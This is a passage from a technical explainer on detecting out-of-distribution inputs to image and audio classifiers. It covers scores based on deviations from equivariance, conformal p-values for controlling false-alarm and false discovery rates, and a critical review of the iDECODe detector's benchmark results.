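total score(x) = score(x; g_1) + … + score(x; g_n).

Suppose an X-ray gives a small deviation under 60% of the transformations in the set. A single random transformation will miss it 60% of the time, but the chance that five in a row all give small deviations is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Drawing more transformations doesn't help with the gravel if its outputs are close to uniform under every transformation. It also helps less when the set is small. Only three of the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees change the image, so draws soon repeat.

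Different transformations seem to provide different information. Bahat and Shakhnarovich measured the KL divergence after a flip, a blur, a conversion to grayscale and two changes of contrast or brightness, and many of the correlations between these measurements were low. Their small error-detecting network had an AUROC of 83.4% when given the logits for the original and a flipped copy, and 84.6% when given those for all five transformed copies.

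In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of adding transformations came from the first few. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and scene images from the LSUN dataset as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 79.5% with one transformation, 86.0% with five and 87.9% with 20.

Comparing a classifier's outputs takes one forward pass, or run of the network, for the original input and one for each transformed copy, so five transformations take six passes and 20 take 21. The softmax baseline takes one pass. In the LSUN example, going from five transformations to 20 would take 3.5 times as many passes and add about two percentage points.

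Transformation prediction takes n passes if the network sees only the transformed copies. The AVT design also has to encode the original, so it takes n + 1 encoder passes if it reuses that encoding. A system that also needs to classify the image may have to run a separate classifier. Processing the copies in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation.

Drawing the transformations at random for both familiar and new inputs also lets us convert the total scores into conformal p-values, which control the false-alarm rate.

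### Adapting measures that average over a dataset

Researchers have developed other measures of learned equivariance to compare whole networks, and these average over many inputs. A detector needs a separate number for each input, so it can use only the parts of these measures that can be computed without averaging.

Kvinge and colleagues define the G-empirical equivariance deviation, where G is a group of transformations. For a classifier that should be invariant, it is

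average over x, average over g, of m(f(g(x)), f̂(x)),

where m is a measure of distance and f̂(x) is the average output over the orbit of x. Without the average over x, this becomes a score for one input. It measures how widely the outputs spread around their own average, so it doesn't treat the original image as special. With only two outputs and squared distance, it is a quarter of the squared distance between them, so it ranks inputs in the same order.

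Kvinge and colleagues use KL divergence for classifier outputs, but they compare each output with the orbit average. This change matters more with KL divergence because the average includes a share of each output, so none of its probabilities can be extremely small compared with the same probability in an individual output. In the earlier example, the photograph that went from 90% to 99.99% cat had a KL divergence of 0.60, close to the X-ray's 0.63. Measured against the average of the two outputs, the mean divergence is 0.04 for the photograph and 0.17 for the X-ray, so the X-ray stands out again, though the gravel still goes undetected.

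*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021) uses a measure that already applies to a single input, the average KL divergence between the network's outputs on two randomly transformed copies of that input. The measure also treats all orientations alike, but it compares individual outputs directly, so a tiny probability in one of them can still produce a large score.

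Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output departs from equivariance as a transformation begins. For a classifier and rotation by an angle t, the Lie derivative is

the rate of change of f(rotate(x, t)) at t = 0.

If rotating an image by 0.1 degrees lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.800 to 0.799, the probability changes at a rate of −0.01 per degree. For outputs that should move with the input, such as a feature map, the calculation first undoes the expected movement. Gruver and colleagues then square the rates, divide their sum by the number of outputs and average over the dataset to get the local equivariance error.

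Leaving out the last average gives a score for one image, which software can compute by automatic differentiation without choosing a step size. But the score works only for transformations that can be arbitrarily small, such as rotations and shifts, not for flips or masks. It can also miss the effects of larger transformations. For example, the network's output for the X-ray might stay constant near 0 and 90 degrees but change sharply at 45. Gruver and colleagues prove that a derivative of zero implies full equivariance to transformations built from small steps, but only if it is zero for every input, including all the rotated versions along the way.

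The Lie derivative also measures effects that may be unrelated to how familiar an input is. Gruver and colleagues trace much of the equivariance error in vision models to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid of pixels shows up as a false coarser pattern. They prove that the aliasing error grows with the strength of this fine detail. A sharp photograph of a familiar striped object might therefore score higher than a smooth but unfamiliar image.

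Both measures require knowing g', the way the output should change. This is simple for a classifier's final output but often not for its inner layers. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, propose a measure that doesn't need this. If a layer is equivariant, its output on an image must determine its output on the transformed image, and the reverse. They test this with the normalized mutual information

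NMI(Y, Y') = 2·I(Y; Y') / (H(Y) + H(Y')),

where Y and Y' are the layer's outputs on the original and transformed images. The entropy H measures how uncertain each output is, and the mutual information I measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. An NMI below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but an NMI of 1 doesn't prove it.

They tried this on all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels, using a filter that responds to changes in brightness from left to right. A half-turn of the image rotates the filter's response and reverses its sign, so comparing the new response with a rotated copy of the original would give a large error. The NMI was still 1, because the original response can be recovered exactly. After a quarter-turn the NMI was 0.195, because the filter then responds to different edges.

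Mutual information is impractical for the continuous outputs of real networks, so Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. CKA compares two tables, one of how similar the layer's outputs are for each pair of original images and one of the same similarities for the transformed images. CKA is 1 if the tables match after centering, apart from an overall scale. An equivariant layer always has a CKA of 1 if g' preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does.

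Neither version works on a single input. One image gives one output before the transformation and one after it, so both entropies are zero and NMI is undefined. CKA is also undefined for one image, and it always equals 1 for two images with different outputs.

A detector could adapt CKA to a single input x by measuring how similar a layer's output on x is to its outputs on a fixed set of familiar reference images. It would then transform x and the reference images and measure the similarities again. If the layer is equivariant and g' preserves lengths and angles, the similarities should stay the same, so their total change could serve as a score. The detector could store the outputs for the original and transformed reference images in advance, so each new input would need only two passes for one transformation. This method would extend the score to inner layers where g' is unknown, but it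 would still need testing on OOD inputs.

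## How can the false-alarm rate be controlled?

A detector needs a threshold for the total score, and the right threshold varies because the usual size of a deviation depends on the network, the loss and the transformations. Kaur and colleagues compare an input's score with the scores of in-distribution examples held out of training, which gives a conformal p-value. Flagging only inputs whose p-values fall below a level the user chooses keeps the false-alarm rate no higher than that level.

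This method, inductive conformal anomaly detection, comes from earlier work and can be used with almost any score. An older version rescored every training example whenever a new input arrived, which could be very slow. The inductive version scores a separate calibration set once and reuses those scores.

### The procedure

The preparation happens once:

1. Split the in-distribution data into a training set and a calibration set of k examples.
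2. Train the network on the training set only.
3. For each calibration example, draw n transformations at random, measure the deviation under each and add them up. Store the k totals.

The detector then handles each new input as follows:

4. Draw n new transformations from the same distribution and compute the input's total in the same way.
5. Count the calibration totals that are at least as large, and compute p = (count + 1)/(k + 1).
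6. Flag the input if p is below the chosen level ε.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and the level is 0.05. If two calibration totals are at least as large as the new one, p = (2 + 1)/100 = 0.03 and the detector flags the input. If 30 are at least as large, p = 0.31 and the detector does not flag it.

The 1 added to the count stands for the new input. Without the added 1, an input that outscored all 99 calibration examples would get p = 0, and the detector would flag it even at a level of 0.001. But 1% of in-distribution inputs outscore all 99, so the false-alarm rate would be 1%, ten times the chosen level.

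### Why the false-alarm rate stays below the level

If the new input is in-distribution, its total comes from the same process as the calibration totals. The k + 1 totals are then exchangeable, which means that every order is equally likely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives a short proof of what follows, assuming no ties. There are (k + 1)! possible orders, and the new total has any given place in k! of them. The probability of each place is therefore

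k!/(k + 1)! = 1/(k + 1).

The new input's rank, counting from the largest total, is the count plus 1. So p is equally likely to be any of the values 1/(k + 1), 2/(k + 1) and so on up to 1. The share of these values below ε is at most ε, so the false-alarm rate is also at most ε.

With 99 calibration examples and a level of 0.05, the detector flags an input if p is 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04, so the true false-alarm rate is 4%. If the detector also flagged p = 0.05, as statisticians usually do, the rate would be exactly 5%. The difference matters more for small calibration sets. With 19 examples, the smallest possible p is 0.05, so a detector that requires p < 0.05 would never flag anything.

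Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate, because the count includes calibration totals equal to the new total. Kaur and colleagues also tried p-values that allow for ties and got essentially the same results.

The proof also requires the random transformations to affect all the totals in the same way, which is why Kaur and colleagues draw them independently for each example. Suppose the detector applies either a flip or a quarter-turn to each input, and familiar photographs score between 0 and 1 after a flip and between 1 and 2 after a quarter-turn. If the detector drew once for the whole calibration set and once more for the new photograph, there would be a 25% chance that the calibration set got flips and the photograph got a quarter-turn. The photograph would then outscore every calibration example, even if it was ordinary. Including the false alarms when both draws match, the false-alarm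 rate would be 27%, compared with 4% when every example gets an independent draw. Using one fixed list of transformations for all calibration examples and all new inputs would also keep the totals exchangeable.

The calibration examples must stay out of training. Training reduces the deviations on the examples it uses, so their totals would be too low to compare fairly with those of new inputs, and the detector would flag too many familiar inputs.

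### Valid p-values from a useless score

The proof does not require the score to measure equivariance. If the detector gave every input a random score, the p-values would still be valid, but it would flag cat photographs and X-rays at the same 4% rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) therefore distinguishes the validity of the p-values from the power to detect anomalies, which depends on the score.

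Converting scores to p-values also doesn't help detect inputs that the score misses, such as the gravel in the earlier example, which would get a larger p-value than the cat.

### How large the calibration set must be

With k held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1). For their audio experiments, Kaur and colleagues held out 15 recordings from each of five classes, or 75 recordings. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/76, or about 0.013, so the detector could not flag any input at a level of 0.01.

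When data are scarce, Hennhöfer and colleagues suggest reusing them. For example, one can split the data into ten parts and train ten networks, each on all but a different part. Each example then gets a score from the network that didn't train on it. This gives finer p-values, but the guarantee is weaker and training ten networks takes a lot of computation.

A small calibration set can also be unrepresentative by chance. In the example with 99 calibration totals, the detector flags anything above the fourth-largest total. If the set contains too few large totals, this threshold is too low and the detector raises too many false alarms. The guarantee holds only on average over all possible calibration sets.

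*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses a known result to describe how the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. If there are no ties, the rate follows a beta distribution, here Beta(4, 96), with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. About 26% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about 4% give a rate above 8%. With 999 calibration examples, the mean is 4.9% and the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

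Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and, at a level of 0.1, measured the false-alarm rate for each set on more than 520,000 other images. The rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the beta distribution predicts. Kaur and colleagues used five random calibration sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each. They reported that the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen level "on average", which is what their theorem guarantees.

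### A guarantee for one calibration set

Most users have only one calibration set, so Bates and colleagues developed corrected p-values with a stronger guarantee. If the user sets the risk δ to 10%, for example, there is at least a 90% probability that the calibration set will keep the false-alarm rate within whatever level the user picks.

The correction uses the fact that, if the threshold is the i-th largest of k calibration scores, the true false-alarm rate behaves like the i-th smallest of k random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Bates and colleagues find limits b_1 to b_k such that, with 90% probability, the i-th smallest number is at most b_i for every i at once. They replace the p-value i/(k + 1) with b_i.

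With 1,000 calibration examples, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The increase is larger with 100 examples, where the same formula raises the smallest p-value from 0.0099 to 0.045 and the next smallest from 0.020 to 0.058. At a level of 0.05, the detector can then flag only inputs that score higher than all 100 calibration examples. This lowers its average false-alarm rate from about 5% to 1%, but the detector will also miss more OOD inputs.

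Novello and colleagues applied the correction to AUROC, which depends on the false-alarm rate at every threshold. They replaced the measured rates with upper bounds that hold with 99% probability. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the softmax baseline's near-OOD AUROC from 87.7% to 86.6%. Most other detectors also lost one or two percentage points. The best methods on these benchmarks often differ by less than that, so some of their apparent advantages may be due to chance.

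### Differences between groups

The guarantee also averages over different kinds of in-distribution input. If cats and dogs are equally common, an overall false-alarm rate of 4% could mean 1% for cats and 7% for dogs. Most false alarms could even come from one rare class.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, found large differences of this kind. They studied the boxes that an object detector draws, and scored each one by how far its features were from those of the known classes. They grouped the boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image. At a level of 5%, they compared ranking all boxes together with ranking each box only within its own group:

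| Dataset | Range of false-alarm rates, ranked together | Range, ranked within groups | AUROC, ranked together | AUROC, ranked within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 0.05–20.1% | 0.8–7.4% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| BDD100K | 0–36.6% | 2.6–5.3% | 94.4% | 95.9% |

Lee and colleagues took the comparison boxes from the detector's training images, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply, which may explain why some false-alarm rates were still above 5%.

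Ranking within groups also improved detection. Small boxes around familiar objects can have higher scores than large boxes around unfamiliar ones, so a single ranking can miss the unfamiliar objects. An equivariance detector could use the same method if deviations vary with something measurable, such as image size. But each group would need its own calibration examples, and a group with only 19 could not produce a p-value below 0.05.

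### When familiar data change

Exchangeability fails if in-distribution inputs change after calibration, for example because a camera lens gets dirty. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, tested this on photographs of manufactured products, with a score based on how poorly an image fits the patterns in normal ones. With four calibration images per product, the smallest possible p-value was 0.20, so they set the significance level to 0.20, which is a target false-alarm rate of 20%. After one kind of image corruption, the false-alarm rate on normal products was 34.1% in one dataset but below 20% in another under the same conditions, so the size and direction of the error are hard to predict.

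An equivariance score may be especially sensitive to such changes, because even a slight drift can weaken learned invariance, as Moskalev and colleagues found.

If the change is known, the calibration examples can be weighted to match the new conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration photographs were taken by day and 10 by night, but half of the new photographs are taken at night. Each daytime example then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night example a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The p-value becomes

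p = (weight of calibration examples scoring at least as high + weight of the new input) / (total calibration weight + weight of the new input).

This works if night photographs themselves haven't changed and the calibration set contains some. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) notes that the weights may be known when the difference comes from how people collected the calibration data. Otherwise someone has to estimate them, and the guarantee is no longer exact.

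Weighting also makes the p-values coarser. In the example, the smallest possible p-value for a night photograph is 5/105, or 0.048, compared with 1/101, or 0.0099, without weights. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes this problem and a randomized alternative. The alternative can produce smaller p-values, but it adds so much noise that the same input may be flagged on one run and not on the next.

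Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend detecting unexpected changes by tracking the p-values over time with a martingale, a running number that does not tend to grow while conditions stay the same. One version starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each new input, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that the number ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A long run of small p-values therefore suggests that something has changed, although the cause could be the camera or a batch of X-rays. When all the p-values come from one fixed calibration set, they are not independent, so the 1% limit is only approximate.

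### Testing many inputs

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most flagged inputs can be false alarms if out-of-distribution inputs are rare. Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs and 50 X-rays. A detector with a 4% false-alarm rate that flags all 50 X-rays also flags about 400 photographs, so about 89% of the flagged inputs are false alarms.

In statistics, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar, where the share is zero if nothing is flagged. Kaur and colleagues use "FDR" to mean "false detection rate", which is the false-alarm rate. Their guarantee does not cover the false discovery rate.

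The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for a batch of m inputs at a chosen maximum, α. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i·α/m, and flags the first i inputs. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60 and an α of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first three.

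The procedure needs a large calibration set if OOD inputs are rare. To flag a single X-ray among 1,000 inputs with an α of 10%, its p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With 99 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the procedure flags either none of the 1,000 inputs or at least 100.

Another complication is that all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure nevertheless controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. They also tested a variant of it, with a target of 20%, on standard anomaly detection datasets. The score came from an isolation forest, a method that doesn't use equivariance. Four of their results show how much the outcome depends on the data:

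| Dataset | False discovery rate, ordinary p-values | False discovery rate, corrected | Outliers found, ordinary p-values | Outliers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 16.3% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 16.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 5.2% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The correction for a single calibration set removed almost none of the detections on Shuttle but most of them on Digits. On ALOI, the false discovery rate was well below the target, but the detector found almost no outliers.

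The false discovery rate is an average, so one batch of flagged inputs can contain a much larger share of false alarms. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the actual share that hold across thresholds simultaneously, so a user can compare several before choosing one.

Some standard tests are unreliable when p-values are computed from the same calibration set, because sharing the set makes them dependent. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues showed that with large numbers of both new inputs and calibration examples, and three times as many new inputs, a Fisher test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 20.5% of the time. They give a corrected version of the test. Dependence also matters when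 a detector combines several p-values for the same input, as some time-series detectors do.

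## How well did the first equivariance-based detector work on images and sounds?

Kaur and colleagues tested their detector, iDECODe, on photographs and sound recordings. The strongest results were on photographs. The score there was the error of a separate network that predicts transformations, so these results are only indirect evidence that a classifier's own deviations from equivariance can reveal unfamiliar inputs.

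### A separate network for images

Kaur and colleagues trained the image network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and kept another 5,000 for calibration. The network uses the AVT design, with an encoder and a small decoder. Its training objective doesn't use class labels, so it doesn't learn to classify objects and is separate from any classifier it protects.

Each transformation scales the picture by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, rotates it by a multiple of 90 degrees, and shifts each corner by up to an eighth of the picture's width and height, or 4 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image. Shifting the corners separately makes the picture look as if it had been photographed at an angle. A three-by-three table of numbers describes each of these projective transformations, and the score is the squared error in the decoder's estimate of those numbers.

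The OOD images came from five other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for each, along with the softmax baseline's:

| OOD images | 1 transformation | 5 transformations | 20 transformations | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.86% | 95.70% | 96.50% | 87.86% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 82.21% | 87.97% | 89.58% | 87.32% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 96.87% | 99.98% | 99.97% | 83.48% |
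| LSUN (scenes) | 79.47% | 85.98% | 87.94% | 89.90% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 72.61% | 78.04% | 79.92% | 83.13% |

Using five transformations instead of one improved results on every dataset by 3 to 7 percentage points. With 20 transformations, iDECODe beat the baseline on SVHN, ImageNet and Places365 but did worse on LSUN and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is the near-OOD case, so the network can probably still estimate transformations on many of its images.

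iDECODe did slightly better than the baseline at a fixed threshold, even on CIFAR-100 and LSUN, the two datasets where its AUROC was lower. With the threshold set so that 90% of CIFAR-10 images passed, the version with 20 transformations detected 51.15% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 50.52% for the baseline. On LSUN it detected 67.54%, compared with 66.14%.

However, the baseline was weaker than it could have been. Kaur and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of the transformation network's frozen encoder, and it reached 91.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.06% for the ordinary classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) reports results for the softmax baseline on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with an AUROC of 91.9% on SVHN, 87.7% on Places365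 and 87.2% on CIFAR-100. iDECODe still scores higher than this baseline on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 it scores about 7 points lower instead of 3. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have prepared their test images differently.

### Why was Places365 so easy?

The AUROC of 99.98% is surprising, because LSUN also consists of scenes and its AUROC with five transformations was only 85.98%.

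Kaur and colleagues also trained a version that used only rotations. Its network had to say which of four ranges the angle came from, each within 10 degrees of 0, 90, 180 or 270. With five transformations, the two versions compare as follows:

| OOD images | Projective transformations | Rotations |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.70% | 92.37% |
| Places365 | 99.98% | 88.15% |
| LSUN | 85.98% | 87.52% |
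| ImageNet | 87.97% | 89.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.04% | 83.08% |

With rotations, the two sets of scenes were about equally easy to detect. The near-perfect result therefore depends on the projective transformations.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the subject of the pictures was responsible. Kaur and colleagues trained another network on the SVHN house numbers, again with projective transformations. The AUROC was between 85.9% and 86.8% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, LSUN and ImageNet, even though these datasets show very different things, but it was 99.99% on Places365. LSUN and Places365 both contain scenes, so it's hard to see why those in Places365 should be so much less like house numbers.

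Low-level differences between the files could explain this. Places365 photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels and have to be shrunk, but Kaur and colleagues don't describe how they did it. Depending on the method, shrinking can leave a picture unusually smooth or give it jagged edges. A network that estimates small shifts of the corners may rely on fine detail, and would then make large errors on unusually smooth or jagged pictures, whatever they showed. Choosing between four ranges of angles should depend more on coarse shapes, which shrinking mostly preserves.

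Resizing has distorted results for other detectors. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that their detector's AUROC was 97.5% on a widely used set of resized LSUN images, but 90.3% on a version with the resizing corrected. Zhang and colleagues left the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images out of their benchmark because obvious artifacts make them very easy to detect.

Nobody has shown that this happened with Places365. Kaur and colleagues suggest instead that datasets may be unfamiliar in different ways, and they leave the question to future work. One could check by shrinking large photographs of cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 subjects with the same software used on the Places365 images. If those photographs also got high scores, the detector would be responding to the resizing. Without such a check, the 99.98% result is weak evidence that iDECODe can detect unfamiliar scenes.

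Comparing the two versions also shows how much the choice of transformations matters. On CIFAR-100, switching to rotations helped more than increasing the number of projective transformations from five to 20, and it brought iDECODe level with the softmax baseline. But a user who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't choose the better set in advance.

### Training on a single class

Researchers had been using transformation prediction to detect unfamiliar images since 2018, usually without describing it as a test of equivariance. They mostly trained each network on a single class, such as the airplanes in CIFAR-10, and counted the other nine classes as OOD. The softmax baseline doesn't work in this setting, because a classifier with only one class always gives that class a probability of 100%.

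Golan and El-Yaniv, in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained a network to tell apart 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations. For each transformation, they recorded the probabilities that the network typically gave on training images, then scored a new image by how well its 72 outputs fitted those patterns. A simpler score, the average probability of the correct transformation, did only slightly worse. They trained one network on cat photographs and another on dog photographs, and the average AUROC for detecting the other animal was 88.8%. None of the earlier methods they tried averaged more than 53%.

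They also showed that the transformation has to visibly change familiar images. They trained a network on handwritten 8s to tell whether a digit had been flipped left to right, then tested whether it could detect 3s as out-of-distribution. An 8 looks much the same after a flip, so the network had little to learn, and the AUROC was only 64.6%. A network trained on 3s detected 8s with an AUROC of 95.7%. Training on 8s with a 7-pixel shift instead of a flip raised the AUROC to 91.9%.

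Hendrycks and colleagues had the network predict separately how far an image had been rotated, moved vertically, and moved horizontally. The detector adds up the probabilities of the correct answers over all 36 combinations of these changes, and a low total suggests that the image is OOD. This raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 90.1%, from 83.3% for rotation alone. A network that had trained on a large collection of other images as examples of OOD inputs did less well, averaging 87.3%.

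GOAD, a detector by Bergman and Hoshen, extended the approach to the broader class of affine transformations. It also added a training loss that groups the features of images that underwent the same transformation.

Tack and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. Their detector, CSI, treats a rotated copy as a different image and also learns to predict the rotation. CSI relies only partly on predicting transformations, because its score combines the rotation predictor's output with the length of the image's feature vector and that vector's similarity to the nearest training image's.

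Kaur and colleagues compared iDECODe with all of these on CIFAR-10, using the rotation version. The second column of the table gives the average AUROCs in their comparison, and the third gives results from other papers:

| Detector | In the iDECODe comparison | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 72 transformations | 82.3% | 86.0% (original paper) |
| Rotation only | 83.3% | 88.4% (rerun with ResNet-18) |
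| Rotation and shifts | 90.1% | 89.8% (rerun with ResNet-18) |
| GOAD | 88.2% | 85.1% (rerun with ResNet-18) |
| CSI | 90.0% | 94.3% (original paper, ResNet-18) |
| iDECODe, 1 transformation | 90.8% | |
| iDECODe, 5 transformations | 91.2% | |

iDECODe came first in this comparison, but the differences are small compared with the effect of changing the network. Rotation prediction alone gained 5 points when Tack and colleagues reran it with ResNet-18. Kaur and colleagues took most of the older results from earlier papers. They reran CSI themselves on a Wide ResNet, the kind of network that the other detectors used, and its average was more than 4 points lower than in its original paper. Using the same kind of network makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but the settings that suited CSI on ResNet-18 may not suit it on a different network.

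The detector most similar to iDECODe is probably the one that uses rotation and shifts. iDECODe's average score was 1.1 points higher, but 0.9 points of that lead came from one class. With airplanes as the training class, iDECODe scored 86.5% and the older detector 77.5%.

The gap between iDECODe and rotation prediction alone is larger, at 7.5 points even with a single transformation. The two detectors use similar rotations, but iDECODe's decoder also receives an encoding of the original image. Its training also includes angles up to 10 degrees on either side of each quarter-turn and a grouping loss like GOAD's. Kaur and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so we can't tell which helped. Using five transformations instead of one added only 0.4 points, probably because the set is so small.

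The comparison on CIFAR-100 is more even, because nearly all the results come from ResNet-18. Each detector trained on one of 20 broad groups of classes, such as trees or insects:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GOAD | 74.5% |
| Rotation only | 77.7% |
| Rotation and shifts | 79.8% |
| iDECODe, 5 transformations | 80.7% |
| CSI | 89.6% |

Here iDECODe was again about one point ahead of the detector that uses rotation and shifts, but CSI beat iDECODe by 9 points and did better on 19 of the 20 groups. CSI needs rotated copies of the training images to serve as OOD examples during training. Kaur and colleagues object to this, but iDECODe also trains on rotated copies. iDECODe's guaranteed false-alarm rate is a stronger point in its favor, though the same conformal procedure would work with CSI's score.

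### Results on larger datasets

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes RotPred, another detector from Hendrycks and colleagues, but not iDECODe. RotPred is a classifier with an extra output that predicts rotation. Its score adds the rotation error to a measure of the classifier's confidence, so the results don't show how well the rotation error works alone.

The table compares RotPred's near-OOD AUROC with the softmax baseline's and with that of the best method that works on an ordinary trained classifier:

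| Training data | RotPred | Softmax baseline | Best method for an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.68% | 88.03% | 90.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.43% | 80.27% | 81.05% |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | 81.59% | 83.34% | 83.69% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.52% | 76.02% | 78.17% |

RotPred was clearly better on CIFAR-10, but its advantage disappeared on the datasets with more classes. It did better on far-OOD images, where its AUROC with all 1,000 ImageNet classes was 90.00%, compared with 85.23% for the baseline. But ASH, which modifies an ordinary classifier's internal activity and needs no retraining, reached 95.74%.

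Zhang and colleagues found that special training methods generally lost their advantage on ImageNet, and suggested that these methods may need larger networks or longer training. The greater variety of the training data may also explain the result. A network that has learned to judge the rotation of 1,000 kinds of object may be able to do the same for a new kind. This would fit Lyle and colleagues' finding that invariance learned from varied clothing images carried over better to digits than invariance learned from digits did to clothing. If so, more training wouldn't necessarily help, because the network would also get better at predicting the rotation of unfamiliar objects. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, since it changes the number of classes, the image size and sometimes the network at once.

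CSI's good results on single classes didn't carry over to multiple classes either. Trained on all of CIFAR-100, it had a near-OOD AUROC of 71.45%, almost 9 points below the baseline. Its classification accuracy was 61.60%, compared with 77.25% for an ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test it on ImageNet because the training needed too much computation.

More recent work hasn't changed this. *RankOOD* (2026) introduces a detector that trains a classifier to rank all the classes in a consistent order, and compares it with 35 others, including CSI but not RotPred. *RankOOD*'s detector averages 85.39% on near-OOD images across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class version of ImageNet, and the softmax baseline averages 83.88%. RotPred averages 83.57% on the same three datasets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, so it would have come slightly below the baseline, despite beating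 *RankOOD*'s detector on CIFAR-10.

### The audio test of a classifier's own invariance

Kaur and colleagues directly tested a classifier's invariance only in the audio experiment. They used the recordings with verified labels from a public collection of sounds in 20 classes, and divided the classes into four sets of five. For each set, they trained a classifier on its five classes and treated the other 15 as OOD. During training they masked random stretches of time and bands of frequency, so that the classifier would learn to give the same answer when part of a recording was missing.

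To score a recording, they masked it again and measured the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities before and after. The softmax baseline used the same classifier, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one on images. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar sounds | Softmax baseline | 1 mask | 5 masks | 20 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 0 (guitars, clapping, coins, crash cymbals) | 59.39% | 62.19% | 65.07% | 66.21% |
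| Set 1 (dishes, engines, farts, fire, fireworks) | 53.77% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 56.18% |
| Set 2 (glass, hi-hats, pianos, rain, slams) | 58.04% | 57.41% | 60.91% | 61.13% |
| Set 3 (squeaks, tearing, footsteps, wind, writing) | 50.07% | 54.35% | 56.56% | 56.83% |
| Average | 55.32% | 56.61% | 59.31% | 60.09% |

With 20 masks, the deviation score beat the baseline on all four sets, by an average of 4.8 points. This suggests that changes in a classifier's output contain some information about whether a sound is familiar. But an AUROC of 60% is not far above chance, so a threshold that caught most unfamiliar sounds would also flag many familiar ones. With a single mask, the score was worse than the baseline on two of the four sets, so the improvement depended on using several masks.

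The reported variation comes from repeating the test with different random masks, so it doesn't show how the results would change if Kaur and colleagues retrained the classifiers. This matters because Lyle and colleagues found that a network's invariance on unfamiliar data varied considerably between training runs.

The weak results may partly reflect a difficult test. The four sets are the 20 classes split in alphabetical order, although Kaur and colleagues say that they grouped the classes by similarity. As a result, similar sounds ended up in different sets. For example, crash cymbals are in Set 0 and hi-hats, which are also cymbals, are in Set 2, so a classifier trained on one has to treat the other as OOD. The softmax baseline was also close to chance, which suggests that these sounds are hard to separate by any score based on the classifier's output.

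Masks may also be a poor choice for some of the sounds. A rotated photograph of a cat still contains the whole cat, but a mask could cover the moment when a door slams. The classifier's answer could then rightly change, which would give a familiar recording a high score.

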